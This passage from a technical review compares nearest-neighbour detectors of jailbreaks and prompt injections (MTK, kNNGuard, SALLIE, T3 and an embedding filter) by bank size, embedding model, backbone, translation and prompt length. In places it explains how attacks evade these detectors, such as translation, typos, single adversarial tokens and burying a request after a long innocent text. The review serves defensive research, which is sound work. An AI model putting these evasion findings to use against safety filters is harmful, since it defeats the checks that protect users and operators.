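| Share of the bank | English recall | English false positives | Arabic recall | Arabic false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
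| 25% (about 3,450) | 94.8% | 63.2% | 52.0% | 15.6% |
| 50% | 96.4% | 71.0% | 59.5% | 20.3% |
| 75% | 97.1% | 73.7% | 63.1% | 23.1% |
| 100% (13,811) | 98.1% | 80.1% | 69.9% | 29.0% |

All of these false positive rates are too high for a chatbot. Even at the lowest, 15.6%, the detector would block about one ordinary prompt in six. In English, using the whole bank instead of a quarter of it caught 3.4 more of every 100 attacks and wrongly flagged 17 more of every 100 ordinary prompts.

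The threshold seems to have stayed the same throughout. It was probably 0.66, the value Alanova and colleagues propose for all languages, because at 0.659 the full bank had almost the same error rates on the Arabic prompts. With a fixed threshold, neither recall nor the false positive rate can fall as the bank grows, so the table doesn't show how recall changes with bank size at a constant false positive rate, which is what a defender would most like to know.

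A rough calculation, not taken from the paper, shows how quickly false positives could build up. Suppose each of $N$ stored attacks wrongly flags an ordinary prompt with probability $p$, independently of the others. The prompt gets through only if every entry lets it through, so

$$\text{FPR}(N) = 1-(1-p)^N, \qquad 1-\text{FPR}(4N) = \big(1-\text{FPR}(N)\big)^4$$

With a quarter of the English bank, the filter let 36.8% of ordinary prompts through. If the entries flagged prompts independently, the full bank would let through $0.368^4$, or 1.8%, and flag 98%. It flagged 80%. For Arabic, the same calculation gives 49%, and the filter flagged 29%.

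The entries must therefore overlap heavily, with many flagging the same ordinary prompts. By this measure, quadrupling the bank was like having 1.6 times as many independent entries in English and twice as many in Arabic. Some of the overlap probably comes from near-copies among the attacks, since Alanova and colleagues removed duplicates but not close variants. Some may also arise because ordinary prompts differ in how many stored attacks they resemble. A terse command might resemble hundreds, and a question about the weather none.

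Overlap between entries slows the rise in false positives but doesn't stop it, so the threshold still has to go up as the bank grows. If entries raised false alarms independently, a bank of 100 attacks could keep false positives at 1% with each entry wrongly flagging about 1 ordinary prompt in 10,000. In a bank of 13,811, each entry could wrongly flag only about 1 in 1.4 million.

### The same trade-off from a smaller bank

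The paper's appendix allows a fairer comparison by giving the full bank's recall and false positive rate on the same dataset at several higher thresholds. In six cases, the full bank's false positive rates are close enough to a smaller bank's to estimate, by interpolation, the full bank's recall at the smaller bank's rate.

| Test prompts | Share of the bank | False positives | Recall | Full bank's recall at the same false positive rate |
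|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian, M2M100 | 50% | 30.5% | 72.0% | 71.9% |
| Russian, M2M100 | 75% | 35.1% | 75.7% | 75.9% |
| Chinese, M2M100 | 75% | 30.7% | 71.8% | 72.0% |
| Chinese, Google Translate | 25% | 32.0% | 74.4% | 74.6% |
| Arabic, Google Translate | 50% | 33.8% | 74.3% | 74.1% |
| Arabic, Google Translate | 75% | 37.9% | 77.2% | 77.6% |

The two recall figures never differ by more than half a percentage point. For these prompts, removing part of the bank had nearly the same effect as raising the threshold with the full bank. The extra attacks made the filter flag more prompts, but didn't make it better at telling attacks from ordinary ones.

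This result may not hold at strict thresholds. At a 30% false-positive rate, the filter flags any prompt that loosely resembles a stored attack, and a few thousand attacks may already provide all the loose resemblances a larger bank would. At 1%, the filter needs a close match, which a larger bank is more likely to contain. The benefit of 13,811 entries over 3,450 could be larger at 1%, but finding out would require a matched comparison at that rate.

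### How many prompts a labelled bank needs

Zhang and colleagues varied the size of MTK's bank on Llama-2, keeping equal numbers of ordinary and harmful prompts. The figures are AUROCs.

| Prompts per class | AutoDAN | DrAttack | GCG | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.912 | 0.830 | 0.771 | 0.838 |
| 800 | 0.927 | 0.959 | 0.929 | 0.938 |
| 1,200 | 0.890 | 0.936 | 0.909 | 0.912 |
| 1,600 | 0.909 | 0.922 | 0.887 | 0.906 |

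Increasing the bank from 200 to 800 prompts per class helped a lot on GCG and on DrAttack, which splits a harmful request into pieces, but hardly at all on AutoDAN. In Zhang and colleagues' figures, the AUROC for all three attacks was lower with 1,600 prompts per class than with 800, although they describe the effect of going beyond 800 as "only marginal gains".

One possible reason is the number of neighbours. MTK averages the ranks of the 10 nearest ordinary prompts, which is 5% of the ordinary prompts in the smallest bank and 0.6% in the largest. If $k$ stayed at 10 throughout, the score depended on a smaller share of the ordinary prompts as the bank grew, which may have made it noisier. Another possibility is that 800 looks best partly because it is the default and the other settings suit it. Tuning $k$ separately for each bank size would help to tell these explanations apart.

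Geometry also gives a reason to expect diminishing returns. The density estimate behind labelled banks implies that the distance to the $k$-th nearest neighbour shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/D}$, where $n$ is the number of stored prompts and $D$ is the number of dimensions the data actually occupy. Quadrupling the bank brings the neighbours 13% closer if $D$ is 10, but less than 3% closer if $D$ is 50.

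### Which prompts, and how many neighbours

The choice of prompts can matter as much as their number. Zhang and colleagues also tested nine banks that each paired one source of ordinary prompts with one source of harmful prompts. The AUROC averaged 0.880, compared with 0.938 for the default bank, which mixes six sources. With harmful prompts from the SafeRLHF dataset, it was 0.929 when the ordinary prompts came from Dolly and 0.818 when they came from UltraChat, a set of generated conversations. That gap of 0.111 is slightly larger than the gain from quadrupling the bank, which supports the researchers' view that diversity matters more than quantity.

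The same test suggests that MTK didn't benefit from sharing a data source with its evaluation. Every jailbreak in the evaluation started from a request in AdvBench, which also supplies some of the stored harmful prompts, so the bank may contain the plain version of a request that a test jailbreak disguises. But banks with harmful prompts only from AdvBench had an average AUROC of 0.885, compared with 0.884 for those with SafeRLHF.

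Zhang and colleagues found that equal numbers of ordinary and harmful prompts worked best, which the rank formula may explain. A jailbreak's rank rises only when harmful prompts are closer to it than ordinary ones, so having few harmful prompts in the bank limits how high the rank can go. With few ordinary prompts, the ten nearest ordinary prompts are further away, so more harmful prompts are closer than they are, even when the new prompt is harmless.

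In a bank as small as kNNGuard's, the choice of each entry matters. Ronchetti replaced half of its 100 short prompts with long ones to improve detection on long inputs. On short inputs, the full detector's AUROC fell from 0.810 to 0.791 with one backbone and from 0.746 to 0.700 with the other. The drop combines the effect of having fewer short prompts in the bank with the effect of changing the means and standard deviations that kNNGuard uses to standardise activations.

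There is less agreement on how many neighbours to use. MTK improved as $k$ rose to 10 and then levelled off. Galinkin and Sablotny's distance search did better with one neighbour than with ten. Azov and colleagues tried 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 neighbours for SALLIE, and 3 worked best on text with the Gemma-3 backbone, 5 with Phi-3.5 and 11 with SmolVLM2. The best $k$ probably depends on how many close relatives a typical attack has in the bank, which differs between banks and between backbones.

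Azov and colleagues kept the size of SALLIE's bank fixed, but their results suggest that more entries would not fix its misses on text. Even with 10,000 related prompt injections in the bank, SALLIE with Phi-3.5 missed 20% of test injections built on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, 32% of those built on hotel reviews and 44% of those built on Dolly. The vectors or the strict threshold are more likely to explain these misses than the size of the bank.

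### One vector per class

A defender could go the other way and compress the bank. Zhao, Dou and Huang took this to its limit in *EEG-Defender* (2024), which stores one average vector for attacks and one for ordinary prompts at each layer. Azov and colleagues reproduced it with the Vicuna-7B backbone and the first 24 of its 32 layers, so the whole bank came to 48 vectors. If $h_\ell$ is the new prompt's last-token activation at layer $\ell$, and $\mu_\ell^{\text{att}}$ and $\mu_\ell^{\text{ord}}$ are the averages, the score is

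$$s(x) = \frac{1}{24}\sum_{\ell=1}^{24}\Big[\cos\big(h_\ell, \mu_\ell^{\text{att}}\big) - \cos\big(h_\ell, \mu_\ell^{\text{ord}}\big)\Big]$$

Once all the vectors have length 1, the bracket is the dot product of $h_\ell$ with the difference between the two averages. Each layer therefore contributes a single direction and a flat boundary between the classes. This works if all attacks lie on one side of the ordinary prompts. But if role-play attacks lie on one side and encoded requests on the other, the average attack falls among the ordinary prompts and resembles neither kind. A nearest-neighbour search over individual attacks would still detect both kinds.

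The reproduction did worse than chance on text. It caught 18% of the harmful questions and 38% of the prompt injections, but wrongly flagged 77% of ordinary prompts. Compression may not be the main cause, though. Azov and colleagues computed the averages from their validation data, so the average ordinary prompt was close to an average exam question, while the test used hotel reviews, yes-or-no questions and general instructions. A fair test of compression would compute the averages from SALLIE's own bank and compare the two detectors on the same backbone.

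### What a large bank costs to search

Azov and colleagues measured how long SALLIE takes to search its bank of 65,000 prompts. They compared each new prompt with every stored one on an ordinary processor, handling the layers in parallel.

| Backbone | Numbers per stored text vector | Reading a 1,000-token prompt | Search, text | Search, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 | 64 | 174 ms | 43 ms | 1,024 ms |
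| SmolVLM2 | 128 | 216 ms | 44 ms | 322 ms |
| Phi-3.5 | 512 | 292 ms | 420 ms | 1,743 ms |

The image searches are slow because they use uncompressed activations of 2,048 to 3,072 numbers each. For Gemma-3, compressing the image vectors to 64 numbers each cut the search time to under 50 milliseconds, with nearly the same accuracy on the validation data.

Storage grows with the number of prompts, layers and dimensions. At 4 bytes per number,

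$$\text{bytes} = 4 \times N \times |\mathcal{L}| \times d$$

Gemma-3's image bank stores 2,560 numbers per prompt for each of 17 layers, so 65,000 prompts need about 11 GB. Azov and colleagues report 10.4 GB, which fell to about 0.3 GB when each vector was reduced to 64 numbers. In total, the stored vectors take 10.7 GB for Gemma-3, 7.0 GB for Phi-3.5 and 3.3 GB for SmolVLM2. The detector loads them once at startup and shares them across requests. Reading the activations also used up to 2.7 GB of memory on each of four graphics cards.

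By the same formula, kNNGuard's 100 prompts and 9 layers need about 9 MB on a backbone with 2,560 numbers per activation, and the search takes almost no time. Alanova and colleagues' filter stores a single vector of 1,024 numbers per prompt, so its 13,811 attacks fit in about 57 MB. A defender with a very large bank of activations can compress the vectors, as SALLIE does for text, or use an approximate index, which skips most of the comparisons but may occasionally miss a true neighbour.

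## How much the choice of embedding model or language model matters

Adding prompts to a bank helps only if the vectors put new attacks near old ones and away from ordinary prompts. This depends on the model that computes the vectors.

### What each kind of vector puts close together

Sentence embeddings mostly reflect a prompt's subject and wording, and the sender's intent makes up little of the vector.

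A simplified calculation shows why this matters for a nearest-neighbour search. Suppose a vector of length 1 has a subject part and an intent part at right angles to each other, and the intent part accounts for a fraction $w$ of the squared length. The cosine similarity of two prompts is then

$$\cos(u,v) = (1-w)\,c_{\text{subject}} + w\,c_{\text{intent}}$$

Let $c_{\text{subject}}$ be 1 if two prompts have the same subject and 0 if their subjects are unrelated, and let $c_{\text{intent}}$ be 1 if they have the same intent and −1 if their intents are opposite. An attack then has a similarity of $1-2w$ to a harmless prompt on the same subject, and $w$ to another attack on an unrelated subject. The other attack is closer only if $w$ is above one third. If $w$ is 0.05, the attack's similarity is 0.90 to the harmless prompt and 0.05 to the other attack.

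A search over embeddings works when the bank holds an attack with the same template or subject as the prompt, but otherwise it tends to return harmless prompts.

Activations may give intent more weight, but early work on jailbreaks in activation space showed that they also reflect subject and style. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Rimsky (2024) combined 352 harmful requests with 24 types of jailbreak and ran them through Vicuna 13B, an open chat model that is easy to jailbreak. For each prompt, they took the activation at the last token of the instruction and subtracted the activation for the same request without the jailbreak.

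At layers 20 and 40, these differences clustered by type of jailbreak. Prompts that cast the model as an evil character mostly grouped together, as did prompts that impose rules on the style of the answer. Ball and colleagues say that a person sorting the jailbreaks by meaning would form much the same groups. An embedding model would probably sort them in roughly the same way.

They also found that the average difference for one type had a cosine similarity of about 0.4 to 0.6 with the average for most other types. When they subtracted the average difference for "evil confidant", an evil-character jailbreak, from the model's activations as it answered, none of the previously successful examples from the twelve types they tested still worked. Subtracting a random vector of the same length left 40% to 100% of them working.

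This is encouraging for a bank that lacks the newest type of jailbreak, but a detector can't repeat the subtraction because it receives only the finished prompt, not the bare request on its own. The subject of the request therefore stays in the vector.

Ball and colleagues built a "harmfulness" direction from pairs of harmful and harmless questions. Bare harmful requests had a cosine similarity of 0.55 with it, and successful jailbreaks had significantly lower values. The model therefore represents the most effective jailbreaks as the least harmful, so a detector that compares them with plain harmful requests at a single layer may miss them.

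SALLIE and K-nearest Contrastive Detection get around this by storing actual jailbreaks, and MTK by following a prompt through all the layers.

### Three embedding models with the same bank

Alanova and colleagues ran their filter with three multilingual embedding models and kept the bank and the scoring rule the same, which makes this the cleanest comparison available. The table shows recall at 1% false positives for English prompts and for their Chinese translations by the model M2M100.

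| Test set | Language | BGE-M3 | multilingual-e5-large | jina-embeddings-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| prompt-injection-safety | English | 25.6% | 24.4% | 12.4% |
| prompt-injection-safety | Chinese | 21.6% | 4.8% | 10.1% |
| safe-guard-prompt-injection | English | 91.9% | 95.2% | 93.8% |
| safe-guard-prompt-injection | Chinese | 80.1% | 74.8% | 85.5% |
| JailbreakBench | English | 23.0% | 15.0% | 19.0% |
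| JailbreakBench | Chinese | 17.0% | 9.0% | 10.0% |
| Aegis 2.0 | English | 3.3% | 3.9% | 3.8% |
| Aegis 2.0 | Chinese | 4.5% | 1.7% | 5.7% |

The choice of embedding model can matter a lot. On Chinese prompts from prompt-injection-safety, BGE-M3 caught more than four times as many attacks as E5. On English prompts, the two caught nearly the same number, and Jina caught half as many as either.

No model was best on every dataset. Averaged over English and all six translated versions, BGE-M3 had the highest recall on prompt-injection-safety and JailbreakBench, and Jina had the highest on the other two. The JailbreakBench figures could easily shift because the set is so small that one or two ordinary prompts determine the 1% threshold, and each percentage point of recall corresponds to a single attack.

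Comparing the models by AUROC would have missed the largest differences between them. On the Chinese prompts from prompt-injection-safety, E5 and Jina had nearly the same AUROC (0.733 and 0.726), but Jina caught twice as many attacks at the strict threshold. In English, E5 had a higher AUROC than BGE-M3 (0.852 against 0.830) but slightly lower recall.

Recall varied far more between test sets than between models. In English, changing the model moved recall by at most 13 percentage points on any one set, while BGE-M3's recall ranged from 3.3% on Aegis 2.0 to 91.9% on safe-guard-prompt-injection. On Aegis 2.0, none of the three models caught more than 7.3% of attacks in any language.

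A better embedding model can fix poor matching between languages, or a tendency to rate ordinary prompts as too similar to attacks, but it can't help the detector catch unsafe prompts that don't resemble the attacks in the bank. Many of the unsafe prompts in Aegis 2.0 follow no jailbreak template, and a perfect embedding model would correctly place them far from a bank of prompt injections.

### Larger embedding models

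All three of those models are fairly small, and a much larger one might do better. Ganguly and colleagues tested embedding models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on six benchmarks of toxic comments and hate speech, mainly to check that they hadn't handicapped the rival detectors by giving them a model with only 0.6 billion. One of those rivals, CIDER, scores a text by its distance to its five nearest neighbours in the safe bank, so it's a useful stand-in for a plain nearest-neighbour detector. The figures below are averages over the six benchmarks. The last column is the share of harmful texts that T3 misses at a 5% false positive rate.

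| Embedding model | CIDER, AUROC | T3 with one-class SVM, AUROC | T3, harmful texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original setup | 0.748 | 0.979 | 10% |
| 4 billion parameters | 0.727 | 0.902 | 34% |
| 8 billion parameters | 0.755 | 0.922 | 31% |

CIDER gained almost nothing from a model 13 times the size. T3 got clearly worse, missing about three times as many harmful texts. On OffensEval, one of the hate-speech sets, T3's miss rate rose from 2% to about 40%.

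The most likely explanation for T3's decline is that the test replaced the three embedding models in its original setup with a single large one, though Ganguly and colleagues don't say this explicitly. If this explanation is right, T3 had 4 numbers per prompt instead of 12, and using several different embedding models matters more than using a large one.

They conclude that T3's advantage comes from its method and not from the embedding model. That is fair when comparing T3 with the rival detectors, which it still beat on average. It fits less well with their other remark, described as a heuristic observation, that T3 stays strong when the embedding models change. Because this test included no jailbreaks, it also gives little evidence of how well T3 would detect them with a new embedding model.

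Ganguly and colleagues also tried to put intent into the embedding directly. They had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, write a short safety analysis of each prompt, and they embedded the analysis together with the prompt. On OR-Bench, where T3 has to separate toxic prompts from harmless ones that sound alarming, this raised the share of toxic prompts that T3 missed from 22% to 33% with the Gaussian mixture and from 25% to 41% with the SVM. They suggest that mistakes in the written safety labels pushed borderline but harmless prompts towards the harmful ones.

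### Changing the backbone

A detector that uses activations depends on its backbone at least as much. Azov and colleagues tuned SALLIE separately for three small vision-language models and report F1 scores over text and images of 0.87 with Phi-3.5, 0.84 with Gemma-3 and 0.52 with SmolVLM2. The results on text alone are different. The last column gives each version's F1 if its error rates stayed the same but only 1% of prompts were attacks.

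| Backbone | F1, text and images | F1, text | Harmful questions missed | Prompt injections missed | Ordinary text flagged | F1, text, 1% attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 39% | 32% | 0.5% | 0.61 |
| Gemma-3 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 20% | 25% | 6% | 0.20 |
| SmolVLM2 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 30% | 76% | 0.2% | 0.51 |

Gemma-3 has the best F1 on the text test set but by far the worst when attacks are rare, because it flags one in 17 ordinary prompts. SmolVLM2 misses three quarters of the prompt injections but raised only one false alarm in 600 prompts. A single false alarm gives only a rough estimate of the rate, but even if the true rate were near 1%, SmolVLM2's F1 would be about 0.34 when 1% of prompts are attacks, still higher than Gemma-3's.

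Much of the difference between backbones on text comes from where the threshold landed. On the test prompts, Gemma-3's false positive rate was 60 times the 0.1% limit that Azov and colleagues set on validation data. Without recall at matched false positive rates, we can't tell which backbone best separates text attacks from benign prompts. SmolVLM2 is clearly weak on images, though, since it missed every visual jailbreak.

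The choice of model made the largest difference on Astra, a set of 140 prompt injections that Azov and colleagues turned into pictures of text. SALLIE caught all 140 with Phi-3.5 and none with Gemma-3. But on VPI-Bench, another set of visual injections, SALLIE with Gemma-3 missed only 1%. An average score would hide this kind of failure, and a defender would find it only by testing each source of attacks separately.

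Gemma-3's activations contained a usable signal. When Azov and colleagues averaged the activations over all positions instead of reading only the last token, SALLIE with Gemma-3 missed 24% of the Astra injections, down from 100%, but the same change made the detector unusable on text. So a detector may miss every attack because it reads activations from the wrong place in the backbone, even if a usable signal is present elsewhere.

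The best layers also varied with the model and the type of input. For text, the search on validation data picked roughly the first half of the layers for Phi-3.5 and Gemma-3 but the second half for SmolVLM2. For images, Gemma-3 did best with its second half. Averaging over a range of layers, as SALLIE does, or weighting them, as kNNGuard does, makes a bad choice of layer matter less. *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes* similarly uses representative vectors from several layers.

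Some settings carry over from one model to another. Azov and colleagues left a fourth model, Gemma-4-E2B, out of the search for settings and gave it the number of neighbours, degree of compression and relative range of layers that had worked for Gemma-3 and Phi-3.5. With the shared threshold, its F1 was 0.62 on text and 0.68 on images. Adjusting only the threshold raised these to 0.79 and 0.98. The shared settings worked much less well for SmolVLM2, where no threshold for text met the limit on false positives, even on validation data.

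Azov and colleagues say that their experiments can't separate the possible causes of SmolVLM2's much worse results. One possible cause is safety training. Phi-3.5's developers describe training it specifically for safety, while SmolVLM2's describe instruction training on text and images. A model that has never learned to refuse may be less likely to represent harmful requests differently. SmolVLM2 is also the smallest of the three models, with 2.2 billion parameters and 24 layers, and it had different training data and a different architecture.

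A cleaner experiment would build the same bank from one model before and after its safety training. MTK's results weakly suggest that detection doesn't depend entirely on safety training. Vicuna, which Ball and colleagues chose because it is so easy to jailbreak, had the lowest mean AUROC of the four backbones that Zhang and colleagues tested, but its 0.923 was not far below the best, 0.953.

### Activations, embeddings or both

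kNNGuard computes both kinds of vector for every prompt, so it allows a direct comparison. Abdelfattah and colleagues argue for activations partly from plots of medical and coding prompts, in which allowed and forbidden prompts separated better by activation than by embedding. They measured this with the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and compares how close points are to their own group and to the nearest other group. The activations improved it by up to 89%.

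That figure is relative, so a rise from 0.18 to 0.34 would qualify. The comparison also changes both the model and the instructions, because the backbone received a system prompt telling it what to classify and the embedding model received no instruction. Medical and coding prompts test whether a user stays on topic, rather than whether a prompt is a jailbreak.

Ronchetti's audit gives better evidence on short prompts (up to 256 tokens). The table shows AUROC with the same bank of 100 prompts.

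| Task | Backbone | Activations only | Activations and embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content (Aegis 2.0) | Qwen3.5-4B | 0.777 | 0.810 |
| Harmful content (Aegis 2.0) | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.706 | 0.746 |
| Made-up answers (HaluBench) | Qwen3.5-4B | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| Made-up answers (HaluBench) | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.992 | 0.992 |

Adding the embedding score raised the AUROC for detecting harmful content by 0.033 with one backbone and 0.040 with the other. Each test used 300 prompts, so an AUROC near 0.78 has a margin of error of about 0.05 either way. The gains are still probably real, because they appeared with both backbones and the versions with and without the embedding score were tested on the same prompts.

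The embeddings performed at chance on made-up answers but did not worsen detection on these short inputs, probably because of kNNGuard's fusion rule. When the activations separate the classes almost perfectly, their scores tend to lie near 0 or 1, so the rule usually selects them as the more confident scores and ignores the embeddings.

kNNGuard uses an old and very small embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2. When Ronchetti replaced it with Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, the full detector's AUROC on short harmful-content prompts rose from 0.746 to 0.790 with Gemma-4 as the backbone. The old model accepts up to 256 tokens, so it was not truncating these prompts, and the gain must come from better vectors. This gain was slightly larger than the one from adding embeddings in the first place. Switching the backbone from Gemma-4 to Qwen3.5 raised the AUROC by about 0.07 when the detector used activations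 alone.

Fusion adds little computation because the embedding model is tiny compared with a 4-billion-parameter backbone, but the defender has to keep a second model and a second set of stored vectors. Abdelfattah and colleagues argue that the second score helps keep the detector reliable across different backbones, and the short-prompt results support them. For that use, a gain of 0.03 to 0.04 in AUROC seems well worth adding a small model.

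Computing the activations takes the most compute. kNNGuard's system prompt changes them, so a defender who uses it can't reuse the activations from when the protected model answers the prompt, and the backbone has to process every prompt an extra time. The extra pass is clearly worthwhile for detecting made-up answers, because embeddings can't detect them at all. It is harder to justify for crude harmful requests, where a defender should first check how well a good embedding model works alone.

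Neither of Ronchetti's tasks is a jailbreak benchmark, and Abdelfattah and colleagues report their main results for the fused detector. A defender who wants to know whether activations or embeddings catch jailbreaks better would have to run both on the same bank and compare their recall at a 1% false positive rate.

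## Whether reworded, translated or lengthened attacks are still caught

A list of exact strings can catch a jailbreak that somebody pastes in unchanged, and it takes almost no compute. A bank of vectors is worth the extra compute only if an altered attack still scores as similar to the original. An exact copy scores 1, so at the threshold of 0.79 that Alanova and colleagues needed on some English test sets, an alteration can lower the similarity by 0.21 before the match fails. Rewording, translation and added text each lower it in a different way. The evidence on rewording is limited. There is better evidence on translation and length, although the length tests used harmful content rather than jailbreaks.

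### New wording

The ideal test would be to paraphrase attacks that a detector catches, check that each paraphrase still works on the target model, and measure recall again at the same threshold. The published results for nearest-neighbour detectors include very little testing of this kind. Abdelfattah and colleagues list paraphrasing and character-level changes among the ways attackers adapt, but their summary of the kNNGuard results gives no scores for the same prompts before and after such changes.

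Alanova and colleagues conclude that similarity to their bank does not generalise reliably to adversarially rephrased content. That may well be true, but their experiments don't isolate the effect of rephrasing, because they translated prompts and did not paraphrase them. They base the conclusion on low recall for JailbreakBench and Aegis 2.0, whose prompts differ from the bank in subject and format as well as wording.

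GuardrailAgent did well on AutoDAN but poorly on PAIR and TAP, which suggests that a detector using a bank of known attacks can still catch reworded attacks as long as they keep a recognisable template.

A benign-only bank stores no attacks, so rewording helps the attacker only if it brings the prompt closer to ordinary ones. The HILL attack tries to do this by posing as a curious student, and T3 still caught nearly all of its prompts. But Ganguly and colleagues did not score the blunt versions of the same requests, so we can't tell whether the rewriting made them harder to detect.

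There is some reason to expect these detectors to catch plainly paraphrased attacks, since sentence embedding models are trained to match texts by meaning. This applies less to typos and ciphers, which break familiar words into unfamiliar tokens. An embedding model may have seen few examples that connect the garbled version with the clean one.

Trained guard models also have trouble with small changes. *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks* (2025) evaluated 15 of them and found that simple changes to the input, such as typos or disguised keywords, could evade most of them. A single adversarial token fooled them 44.5% of the time on average. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) gives an example in which a guard model judges answers instead of prompts. One polite refusal got a safety score of 0.98, and another with much the same meaning got 0.41. A defender who replaces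 a bank with a classifier because of rewording would therefore still have this problem. It is unknown which of the two handles rewording better, because both papers study trained guard models.

### Another language

The effect of translation has been tested with much better controls. Alanova and colleagues translated every test prompt, both harmful and ordinary, but kept the bank in English. The table gives recall at 1% false positives with the embedding model BGE-M3. In the translated columns, the first figure is for M2M100 translations and the second is for Google Translate.

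| Test set | English | Russian | Chinese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe-guard-prompt-injection | 91.9% | 82.9%, 85.3% | 80.1%, 87.7% | 78.5%, 82.3% |
| prompt-injection-safety | 25.6% | 22.2%, 22.2% | 21.6%, 22.8% | 20.1%, 21.1% |
| JailbreakBench | 23.0% | 14.0%, 18.0% | 17.0%, 21.0% | 17.0%, 21.0% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 3.3% | 5.2%, 5.8% | 4.5%, 5.3% | 6.1%, 6.4% |

On safe-guard-prompt-injection, where attacks follow templates, translating them reduced BGE-M3's recall from 91.9% to between 78.5% and 87.7%. A list of exact English strings would have caught none of the translated prompts. With the other two embedding models, recall on these prompts ranged from 74.8% to 91.3%, so the result doesn't depend on BGE-M3.

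On Aegis 2.0, the most varied of the four, recall was between 3% and 6% in every language. Translation did not reduce it because recall was already so low.

The two translation systems word the same prompt differently in the same language, so comparing them gives a rough test of how wording affects detection. Recall was equal or higher for the Google version in all twelve pairs in the table, by up to 7.6 percentage points. Some of that gap must come from translation quality. Still, it suggests that changes of wording within a language can lower recall by several points even when nobody is trying to evade the filter.

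The paper gives conflicting results for how much translation hurts detection on safe-guard-prompt-injection. One table gives AUROCs of 0.847 to 0.884 for the translated prompts, and another gives 0.977 to 0.991 for the same embedding model. The recall figures are more consistent with the higher set. On the Arabic version from M2M100, for example, the filter caught 78.5% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate. Those attacks alone contribute about 0.78 to the AUROC. For the total to be only 0.855, the remaining attacks would have to score below ordinary prompts about 65% of the time, which is worse than guessing. This is possible but unlikely, and the Russian figures are even harder to reconcile with the lower AUROCs.

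The recall figures in the table also depend on setting a separate threshold for each language. On prompt-injection-safety, Alanova and colleagues needed a threshold of 0.79 to keep false positives near 1% in English, but only 0.73 to 0.75 for the translations. Translated prompts, harmful or not, are a little less similar to an English bank. A defender who used the English threshold for Arabic prompts would flag very few ordinary ones, but would also miss attacks that a lower threshold would catch.

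Translation matters more than the recall figures suggest because it also makes attacks more likely to work. With no filter, 14 of the 500 attacks from prompt-injection-safety succeeded against Qwen3-4B in English. In Russian, 60 succeeded in the Google version and 214 in the M2M100 version. The M2M100 translations, which the filter catches less often, worked more often than the Google ones in every language on both Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

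The filter therefore prevents fewer successful attacks when they are translated. On safe-guard-prompt-injection, it prevented 87% of successful English attacks on Qwen3-4B and 96% of those on Llama. For the translations, it prevented 44% to 60% on Qwen3-4B and 59% to 77% on Llama. Part of this gap comes from the threshold, which seems to have been about 0.70, stricter than needed to keep false positives within 1%.

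All of these are machine translations of English attacks. Somebody writing a jailbreak in Arabic might use a scenario or phrase that has no counterpart in an English bank, and the filter would have nothing to match it against. Alanova and colleagues acknowledge this limit and propose banks with entries specific to each language.

Ganguly and colleagues say T3 works across more than 14 languages without retraining. Its one-class SVM version had an AUROC between 0.976 and 0.982 in every language on two benchmarks, RTP-LX (toxic prompts in 14 languages) and XSafety (unsafe prompts in 9). DuoGuard, a trained guard model, ranged from 0.782 to 0.969 on XSafety.

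The test's weakness is that the safe prompts all came from a single dataset, OpenAssistant, and only the harmful prompts changed from one language to the next. The test therefore shows that T3 can distinguish harmful Japanese prompts from OpenAssistant's safe prompts, but not from ordinary Japanese prompts. A detector that flagged all Japanese text would do very well on it.

That matters particularly for a benign-only bank, where the likely failure is flagging a harmless question as unusual because few stored prompts share its language. Alanova and colleagues also translated the ordinary prompts, so their false positive rates cover harmless questions in each language. Neither RTP-LX nor XSafety tests translated jailbreaks, and in English T3 did far better on toxic text than on jailbreak benchmarks.

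### The same request in a longer text

kNNGuard's standard bank contains only short prompts, and Ronchetti tested what happens when the incoming prompts are much longer. The test used harmful content from Aegis 2.0, with 248 to 300 prompts in each of three length bands. The longest prompts ran to more than 6,000 tokens. The figures are AUROCs averaged over the two backbones.

| Prompt length | Activations only | Activations and embeddings |
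|---|---|---|
| Up to 256 tokens | 0.742 | 0.778 |
| 257 to 1,000 tokens | 0.682 | 0.773 |
| Over 1,000 tokens | 0.554 | 0.721 |

On the long prompts, the activations were barely better than chance. The embeddings alone still performed well, with an AUROC of 0.785, and adding the activations made the results worse. kNNGuard's fusion rule favours the more confident score, which on long prompts can be a misleading activation score.

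Ronchetti traces the problem to three causes. The most important for the activations is that they shift as a prompt gets longer, because the final token draws on more context. On the benchmark of made-up answers, the average activation of short allowed prompts had a cosine similarity of 0.84 with the bank's average for allowed prompts on one backbone and 0.91 on the other. For prompts over 1,000 tokens, the similarity was about 0.25 on both.

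A simplified calculation shows why this is so damaging. Suppose that a long prompt's standardised activation is $c + \delta$, where $c$ reflects its content and $\delta$ is a shift that depends only on length. For a stored vector $z_i$ of length 1, the cosine similarity is

$$\cos(z_i,\, c+\delta) = \frac{z_i \cdot c + z_i \cdot \delta}{\lVert c+\delta \rVert}$$

The denominator is the same for every stored prompt, so the ranking depends only on the numerator. If $\delta$ is large, the term $z_i \cdot \delta$ dominates the numerator. This term is the same for harmful and harmless prompts of that length, so they all get roughly the same 13 neighbours and vote, whatever their content.

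Truncation is another cause, as kNNGuard's embedding model ignores everything after the first 256 tokens. This had little effect on detection on Aegis 2.0, because the harmful material ran throughout each long prompt. The first, middle and last 256 tokens all gave AUROCs between 0.81 and 0.88. But a jailbreak may put its harmful request after a long, innocent story, in which case the embedding model never processes the request.

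The last cause is dilution. One vector represents thousands of tokens, so a single harmful passage may have little effect on it.

### Repairing the bank for long prompts

Ronchetti tried several repairs that need no training. The table shows AUROCs on the prompts over 1,000 tokens, again averaged over the two backbones.

| Setup | Activations | Embeddings | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short bank only | 0.554 | 0.785 | 0.721 |
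| One bank, half short and half long | 0.672 | 0.895 | 0.876 |
| Separate banks for short and long prompts | 0.722 | 0.894 | 0.886 |
| Separate banks, embedding model that reads the whole prompt | 0.722 | 0.847 | 0.828 |
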